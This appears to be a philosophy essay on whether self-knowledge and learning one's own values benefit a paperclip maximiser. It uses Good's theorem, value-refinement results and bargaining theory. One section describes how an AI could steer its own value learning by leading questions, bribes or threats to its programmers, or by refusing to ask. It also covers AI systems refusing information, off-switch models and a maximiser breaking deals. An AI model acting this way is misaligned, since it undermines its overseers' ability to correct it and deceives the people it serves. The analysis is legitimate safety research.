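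The case for valuing self-knowledge for its own sake seems stronger when the agent is conscious. Schwitzgebel's comparison with the oysters suggests at most that knowledge improves a world that already contains bliss. An unconscious maximiser has knowledge but no experience, and the comparison does not show that knowledge alone is worth anything. Kriegel notes that a sufficiently well-organised system of beer cans could pass information around in all the ways that consciousness does. If self-knowledge without experience were good in itself, a printer that correctly reported low ink might make the world slightly better. A defender of that view could accept this conclusion, or reply that a printer has no beliefs and so knows nothing.

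A conscious maximiser is a better candidate, but harder to judge fairly. Readers may imagine that it is curious about itself or relieved to understand itself, though the description includes neither feeling. If learning about itself pleased it, we might be valuing the pleasure rather than the knowledge. To keep other things equal, we have to imagine a mind that is aware of the new fact but does not care about it at all, and the gain then looks small again.

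In the last case, self-knowledge makes the maximiser more effective. *What Good is Self-Knowledge?* (Nguyen, 2015) argues that self-knowledge improves our chances of survival because we can assess our own mental states and adjust our behaviour. A maximiser could benefit in the same way. In an empty galaxy, this means more paperclips, which most humans would regard much as Schwitzgebel regards iron. If people live within the maximiser's reach, they may die. Self-knowledge can still be good in itself, just as a painting is still beautiful when its owner sells it to pay for a massacre. But the world as a whole would be far worse, and Schwitzgebel would not give up too much happiness for self-knowledge.

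Some people will think that self-knowledge in such an agent has no value at all, rather than too little to outweigh the harm. They could compare a torturer who understands his own cruelty perfectly with one who does not. If the first man seems no better, self-knowledge is not always good in itself. If he seems slightly better, this may be because understanding his cruelty could lead him to remorse, which would be a good effect of the knowledge and not a value of the knowledge itself. Self-knowledge would not have that effect in a maximiser.

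### Whose attitudes make self-knowledge good

Schwitzgebel's admission that he is reporting his own values weakens his argument less if value depends on our attitudes. Imagining self-knowledge added or removed is the kind of exercise that Lewis's account calls for. Someone who finds that she values self-knowledge after doing this has some evidence that it is a value, at least for people like her. A realist needs a further reason to think that her reaction tracks the truth.

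If human attitudes decide the matter, the maximiser's self-knowledge is good if humans would value it on reflection, even though the maximiser would not. The answer then depends on exactly what humans value. One person may value self-knowledge whoever has it, while another may value it only in creatures that can feel, or only as part of a good life. The members of Schwitzgebel's distant culture are happy, and all these people would wish it well, but they may disagree about the maximiser.

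If value depends on the maximiser's own attitudes, self-knowledge is valuable only as a means to paperclips. The maximiser would give up everything it knew about itself for one extra clip if this did not reduce its later output. The devoted maximiser would do the same as long as it stayed the same kind of agent, because it wants to be that kind of agent and doesn't care whether it knows that it is. A designer could give a maximiser the additional final goal of understanding itself, which would make self-knowledge good relative to that agent, but she could equally give it the goal of knowing as little about itself as possible.

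Even when only human attitudes count, the object view and the satisfaction view disagree about self-knowledge, as they do about paperclips. If we favour self-knowledge in all minds and a maximiser outlives us, what it learns about itself after we are gone is still good on the object view but worth nothing on the satisfaction view.

### Self-knowledge as a condition and as a good

Attitude-based theories also treat self-knowledge as a condition of valuing well, which is easy to confuse with treating it as a value. Full-information accounts require a person to know certain facts, including some about herself. For example, a woman who does not realise that she craves approval may mistake the craving for a love of music. She has to correct this mistake before her wants are a good guide to what is valuable for her. She needs self-knowledge to value well, as a juror needs to stay awake to reach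 a fair verdict, but it may not be among the things she values when she does so.

Kant held that knowing oneself is the first command among our duties to ourselves. On MacKenzie's interpretation, in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to Self-Knowledge* (2025), it comes first because it helps to create the unity that an agent needs to be a moral agent at all. She also looks for moral value in self-scrutiny that fails. If honest self-scrutiny can be worth something even when it produces no knowledge, some of the value that people see in self-knowledge may belong to the honesty. A maximiser also checks itself for faults, but only to raise its output.

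Cassam's scepticism about necessary conditions also applies here, since a mother can love her children wisely without examining her feelings for them. Self-knowledge often helps people to value better, because they can use some of their attitudes to correct others. Someone who discovers that she has a racial bias can set it against her belief in fairness and try to change. But a paperclip maximiser has no attitudes that count against making paperclips, so learning exactly what it wants only makes it better at pursuing that goal, which is an improvement by its own standard.

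## What decision theory says an agent gains by learning its own values

Most results in decision theory on the value of learning concern facts about the world, but a maximiser that isn't sure what it wants can apply the same reasoning to its own goal.

### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024) recounts Ayer's example of two gamblers and a horse called Eclipse in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. One gambler knows only that a champion jockey will ride Eclipse, while the other knows this and much more. Each can correctly calculate Eclipse's chance of winning given what he knows, so it isn't obvious why the better-informed gambler has the better guide to betting.

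The mathematician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a three-page note in 1967. His theorem is about expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value to an agent multiplied by its probability. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. If the evidence might change its choice, the agent expects to do better. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published closely related arguments in 1931.

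Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse pays $1 if it wins and costs $2 if it loses, so either bet loses 50 cents on average and you do better not to bet. But horse A has a three in four chance of winning if it rains, and horse B has the same chance if it's sunny. If you hear an accurate weather report first, you can bet on the horse that the weather favours and expect to gain 25 cents.

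In general, if E stands for each thing the agent might learn and P(E) for its probability, then

Σ P(E) × (best expected utility given E) ≥ best expected utility now

An agent that learns its own values before acting can always ignore what it learned and do what it would have done anyway, so learning can't lower its expected utility. It can also choose the best option given what it learned, instead of one option that has to serve for every possibility.

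The theorem holds only under certain conditions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that looking at the evidence must not change what the agent can do afterwards. Costello violates this condition in an Abbott and Costello film when he has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalise, which means adopting the probabilities it had already assigned on the supposition that the evidence is true, and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who would do better not to see the result of an experiment, because he expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows.

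Neth argues that even someone who never makes a mistake should not be certain that she will conditionalise, because she might, for example, have a stroke. It can then be rational for her to refuse free information. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) extends the argument to AI systems. Conditionalising exactly can take more computation than even a powerful system can manage, and an advanced system would probably realise that its updating might go wrong. This gives it reason to refuse free information in some situations, though not necessarily many.

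An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may also avoid evidence, because evidence can mislead. Ahmed and Salow go further in *Don't Look Now*, arguing that Good's theorem may be false. They think an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking for the answer first is rational only as a way of doing this.

### A maximiser unsure of its goal

Suppose a maximiser has credence 0.6 that its goal is paperclips only and 0.4 that it is all fasteners. It can build either plant X, which makes only paperclips, or plant Y, which makes only other fasteners. We also suppose that X is worth nothing if the goal is all fasteners, because making its clips would use up better fasteners already in stock.

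| Choice | Worth if the goal is paperclips only | Worth if the goal is all fasteners | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build X now | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Build Y now | 0 | 80 | 32 |
| Learn the goal, then build the better plant | 100 | 80 | 92 |

If the maximiser has to choose now, it builds X and expects 60. If it learns its goal first, it expects 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92, so learning is worth 32. With credence 0.9 in paperclips only, learning is worth 8. If it is already certain that its goal is paperclips only, it expects 100 either way, so learning is worth nothing. The maximiser that philosophers usually describe has an exact goal and knows what it is, so it gains nothing from this kind of learning.

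The calculation assumes that we can measure worth on both readings in the same units. If we counted success with fasteners in units half as large, plant Y would be worth 160 on that reading. Its expected value would rise to 64, and the maximiser would build Y if it had to choose at once, even though nothing about the plants had changed. Whoever designs an agent to be unsure of its goal therefore has to decide how to weigh success on one reading against success on the other.

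The 32 units measure success only by the maximiser's own goal. Suppose building plant Y would destroy a town. Without learning its goal, the maximiser builds X and the town survives. If it learns its goal first, there is a 40% chance that it will build Y and destroy the town. Now suppose the town stands on the site of plant X instead. Learning then gives the town its only chance of survival. Learning is worth 32 units to the maximiser in both cases.

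We also can't add the 32 units to anyone else's gains or losses, because multiplying all the maximiser's utilities by ten would turn 32 into 320 without changing any of its choices. Neth notes that Good's argument does not work when one agent decides whether another should learn something, a limitation Good himself discussed in 1974. People who ask whether a maximiser should understand itself better are in this position.

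Other people do gain if the agent's goal is their good. Neth discusses the Off-Switch Game, a model in which a robot wants to satisfy a human's preferences but isn't sure what they are. In an example Neth takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, all values equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. Asking Alice and doing as she says has an expected value of 18, because she will turn down the hotel if she would dislike it. If Rob instead thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, the figures are 40 and 40.5. Asking therefore adds 8 when Rob is very unsure whether Alice would like the hotel, but only 0.5 when it is fairly confident that she would.

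These are gains for Alice because Rob's designers made her preferences its goal. But Neth points out that obeying her may not be Rob's best policy if it could misunderstand her. If Rob misheard one answer in twenty, doing whatever it heard would be worth about 38.5 in the confident case, less than booking without asking. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because Rob could still listen to her without committing to obey.

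### Refining a goal

In the plants example, the maximiser has a complete list of readings and only needs to find out which is right. Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot modelled uncertainty about values this way in the 1970s. Good's theorem covers such cases because the right reading can be treated as one more unknown fact. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) studies agents that have no such list because there are distinctions they haven't noticed. For example, a maximiser may never have considered whether it cares how long a clip lasts.

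London and Mohseni use a framework developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which acts, facts about the world, and outcomes are all propositions, and an agent assigns each one a probability and a utility. Any proposition can be divided into more specific ones, so "I build a plant" covers "I build a plant that makes steel clips" and "I build a plant that makes plastic clips". An agent that has thought little about its situation sees only the broad option. London and Mohseni model value refinement as dividing such an option in two and working out what each part is worth.

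They make two assumptions about what the agent expects. One is the refinement reflection principle, which requires the present value of an option to equal its expected value after refinement. In symbols,

U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

where U₀(A) is what the agent now thinks option A is worth, u₁ and u₂ are what it will think the two halves are worth, q is the probability it will then assign to carrying out A in the way u₁ describes, and E is the average over everything it might conclude. An agent that expected to think better of an option after reflection should think better of it already. The other assumption, refinement uncertainty, is that the agent thinks the two halves might differ in value.

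Suppose the maximiser values "build a plant" at 60 and would be equally likely to build a steel plant or a plastic one. It thinks there is a 50% chance that, on reflection, it will value the steel plant at 90 and the plastic plant at 30. Otherwise it will value both at 60. The two plants average 60 in either case, so the reflection principle holds. But if the maximiser reflects first, it can choose the steel plant when that is better, which raises its expected value to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75, so refinement is worth 15.

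London and Mohseni prove that under their assumptions the gain is always positive. The larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them, and larger if the numbers differ and both have some weight. Since the agent thinks the two halves might differ in value, it expects the better half to be worth more than the option as a whole.

The theorem compares reflection with a rather careless alternative, in which the agent decides to build a plant and leaves the material to chance. A real maximiser has to choose a material before it can make any clips. If it would notice at that point that it prefers steel, reflecting earlier gains it nothing extra. London and Mohseni could say that the agent is still refining its values, only later. That seems right, but it means the gain from reflecting first depends on how much the agent would otherwise have left to chance.

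The reflection principle can also fail. Skyrms explains that Good's theorem doesn't hold in Jeffrey's original decision theory, where an act's value depends partly on what doing it would indicate. In his version of Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she expected you to take it alone. If she offers you a look inside first, Jeffrey's theory implies that you should refuse, because you know that after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty. If reflecting on its goal were similarly bad news for the maximiser, it would expect its options to look worse afterwards, which would violate the reflection principle.

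London and Mohseni also apply refinement to agents with conflicting values. A person torn between honesty and compassion may think through different ways of telling a friend the truth and find one that is both kinder and more honest than saying nothing. She then doesn't have to weigh kindness against honesty. London and Mohseni show that this has some chance of happening, provided the agent already thinks it possible. A maximiser that wanted both paperclips and staples might likewise discover a machine that made more of each, but one that wants only paperclips has no such conflicts to resolve.

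### Learning that costs too much

Thinking takes time and other resources, and a maximiser that spends a year studying its goal loses a year's paperclips. In the plants example, it should build X at once if the resources needed for learning are worth more than 32. London and Mohseni also consider agents that can refine their values repeatedly, where each refinement uses resources of the same value but is worth less than the one before. Such an agent should continue as long as the next refinement is worth at least as much as the resources it uses. If successive refinements were worth 32, 12 and 4, and each used resources worth 5, the maximiser should stop after two and would be 34 better off.

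An agent may find it hard to tell when it has reached this point, because it has to estimate the value of a distinction before making it, and the returns from further refinement may not fall steadily. A maximiser might settle a dozen trivial questions about the shape of clips and then discover that it had never asked whether simulated clips count. An agent with an exact goal, however, gains nothing from further refinement and so has no reason to spend resources on it.

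### Agents that steer what they learn

Agents that learn their values from people may be able to influence what they learn. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls this motivated value selection. An agent could ask leading questions, wait until the people it asks are tired, bribe or threaten them, or avoid asking at all.

This can happen when the agent judges its future choices by its present mixture of goals. The maximiser with two plants currently values X at 60 and Y at 32. If it learns its goal, it has a 60% chance of building X and a 40% chance of building Y, so it values learning at 48.8 (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 32). That is less than the 60 it expects from building X at once, so it refuses to learn. Its mistake is to value Y at 32 even in the case where it has learned that its goal is all fasteners and Y is worth 80.

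An agent that avoids this mistake may still have reason to avoid learning its true values. Armstrong imagines an agent evenly split between wanting to bake cakes and wanting to cause deaths. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It knows that if it asks its programmers, they will tell it that cake is right, and it will then bake a cake worth 1. As long as it doesn't ask, its design keeps it evenly split, so it values three deaths at 1.5. It therefore chooses not to ask and causes the deaths.

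The agent gains by not asking only because it fails to act on what it already knows. In probability theory, someone who knows what she will believe after rationally considering new evidence should believe it now. Armstrong proposes a similar rule for values, conservation of expected ethics, which says that no action should change, on average, the agent's credence that a given goal is the right one. An agent that follows this rule and foresees the programmers' answer already prefers cake, so it gains nothing by not asking.

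This rule must also hold conditional on any particular fact. Suppose the agent can make three of whichever is easier, cakes or deaths, and only one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is easier. If it asks about values, a reliable source will tell it that the harder goal is the right one. Asking leaves its credence in each goal at a half on average, so the simpler rule allows it to refuse to ask. But if cake is harder, asking would predictably move it towards cake, and Armstrong's full rule forbids this difference between asking and not asking.

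According to Armstrong, an agent that follows the full rule looks for information about its values only to make better decisions. If it couldn't affect the world, it wouldn't care about learning them. Armstrong admits that it is unclear how to build such an agent, and he proposes an easier design in which the agent neither seeks nor resists changes to its goal. Whenever its goal changes in an approved way, a correction to its utility cancels any gain or loss it could expect from the change. A paperclip maximiser built this way would let its designers switch its goal to staples, but it would also sacrifice anything it was going to value later for a few extra paperclips now.

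### Discovering a goal and acquiring one

The same rule helps distinguish discovering a goal from acquiring one. Suppose the maximiser values a steel-clip plant and a plastic-clip plant at 60 each. Its designers have tossed a coin and are about to reprogram it. If the coin landed heads, the maximiser will value the steel plant at 90 and the plastic one at 30, and if it landed tails, the reverse. The average for each plant is still 60, so this case satisfies London and Mohseni's formal assumptions. After being reprogrammed, the maximiser will build the plant it then values at 90, for an apparent gain of 30. But by its present standard it gains nothing, because it values either plant at 60.

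London and Mohseni intend their theorem to cover only agents that specify more exactly what they are already committed to, but their reflection principle does not exclude the coin toss. Armstrong's full rule does exclude it, because if the coin landed heads, reprogramming the maximiser would predictably move it towards steel, while leaving it alone would not.

With people, it can be much harder to tell whether someone has discovered her values or changed them. Someone who eats ant larvae for the first time and enjoys them has learned what they taste like, but it is less clear that she has learned something about her values, because there may have been no fact about whether she liked them before she tried them. An adult who abandons the ideals of her teens may have realised that she never cared about them, or she may have cared deeply and then changed. People describe themselves in both ways,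 as in "I thought I wanted that" and "I used to care about that".

Perhaps people learn about their values by treating pleasure and disgust as evidence. If the woman feels disgusted when someone tells her what she has eaten, she might attribute this to an automatic aversion to insects and decide that she values the food after all. She would be reasoning like someone who sees a wet pavement, remembers that the sprinkler was on, and becomes less confident that it rained. But two people with the same feelings might disagree about which feelings to discount. If both wanted to enter a machine that would give them a lifetime of pleasant illusions, one might count that wish as part of her values while the other dismissed it as a malfunction. Further feelings might not settle the matter. Evidence often leaves some uncertainty about real things too, but that does not show that there is a fact about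 values for the evidence to reveal.

If the maximiser's designers stored an exact goal in a file that it hasn't read, its credences of 0.6 and 0.4 concern a real fact, and it is right to expect 92 from reading the file. If nothing settles whether its goal includes other fasteners, those credences aren't about anything. The maximiser could then adopt the paperclips-only reading, build plant X, and get 100 by that standard. This looks better than 92, but the maximiser would have learned nothing about itself. Petersen called this kind of move thinkful wishing.

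### Refinement in conflicts

Good's guarantee can fail when other people respond to what an agent learns. If card players know that one of them has seen the next card, they may refuse to bet with her, in which case she would have done better not to look. London and Mohseni argue that refining one's values can still help in conflicts, even in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

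Suppose a human and a maximiser are contesting a valley in such a game. The maximiser divides "take the valley" into "take the iron under the valley" and "take the soil". If both players turn out to prefer that it take the iron, it drops the other plan, and both may do better than they had expected. London and Mohseni argue that if the players disagree about which plan is better, their total payoff does not fall on average. Since the players keep the variants they both prefer and discard the rest, they can expect their total payoff to rise above zero.

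London and Mohseni say that this result requires only that the two players' interests in the new variants are not perfectly opposed. Their proof makes the stronger assumption that variants better for one player don't tend to be worse for the other. This may well be false of humans and a maximiser, because plans that produce more paperclips will often use more of the land, energy and metal that people need. The result is also about the players' total payoff in the best equilibrium, where an equilibrium is any outcome in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The players might reach a worse equilibrium, and one player might take all of the gain.

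London and Mohseni's most hopeful result concerns bargaining. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange together, and both want it. If they think only of sharing the fruit, each can hope for about half. When they think about why they want it, they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so each can have everything they wanted.

London and Mohseni generalise this using John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. The solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, where a side's gain is how much better off it would be than with no deal. They divide a resource into two parts, such as seeds and rind, which the sides may care about to different degrees. They conclude that both sides can expect to gain, and that their gains are largest when each cares most about the part the other cares about least.

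The proof depends on the claim that if new deals become possible, and some are better for both sides than the old one, Nash's solution will give both sides more. This isn't true in general. Suppose each side gets 0 if they fail to agree and 75 under the old deal. Two new deals then become possible. One gives the maximiser 80 and humans 76, which is better for both, and the other gives the maximiser 100 and humans 70. Nash's solution selects the deal with the highest product, which is the second, at 7,000, compared with 6,080 for the first and 5,625 for the old deal. Humans therefore lose 5.

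Humans can also lose within London and Mohseni's own model. Suppose the resource consists of iron and water, and that a very small share of either is worth half as much as all of it, with further shares adding value at a nearly steady rate. Splitting both evenly is then worth about 75 out of 100 to each side. Now suppose the maximiser turns out to care only about iron, while humans give 70% of the weight to iron and 30% to water. Under Nash's solution, the maximiser gets more than 90% of the iron, which is worth about 96 to it. The humans get the rest of the iron and all of the water, which is worth only about 68 to them. Two parties equally likely to end up in either position could still expect to gain, but humans who foresaw that the maximiser would have narrower interests should expect to lose.

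### Whether humans would share the gains

Humans and a maximiser can sometimes both gain from learning their own values. Suppose the maximiser realises that only steel clips count, while humans realise that they care far more about living planets than about dead asteroids. They could agree that the maximiser will mine the asteroids and leave the planets alone. Humans would be better off by their own standard, partly because the maximiser understood its goal better.

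A maximiser has reason to bargain only if it needs humans' agreement. London and Mohseni assume that both sides would do equally well without a deal, but a powerful maximiser might do very well without one. Suppose it can take a territory worth 100 by force, fighting would destroy 5 units, and humans would be left with nothing. It will reject any deal that gives it less than 95. If each further unit is worth the same to both sides, Nash's solution gives it 97.5 and humans 2.5. If fighting destroyed nothing, no deal could leave both sides better off.

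London and Mohseni assume that the consequences of failing to agree stay the same while the sides refine their values. But a maximiser that understands its goal better may also plan better and become harder to resist, which would weaken the humans' bargaining position. Humans would also need a lasting way to enforce the deal, since the maximiser would break it as soon as doing so yielded more paperclips. London and Mohseni acknowledge that their results about conflict assume common knowledge, meaning that both sides know the relevant facts, know that the other knows them, and so on. People who can't inspect a maximiser's goal may not know whether it has lost interest in their planet or is only saying so.

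What the maximiser learns about its goal also affects which resources it wants. It may have little use for forests if it discovers that only steel clips count, but if plastic clips count too, it has a reason to want anything that contains carbon, including trees and people.
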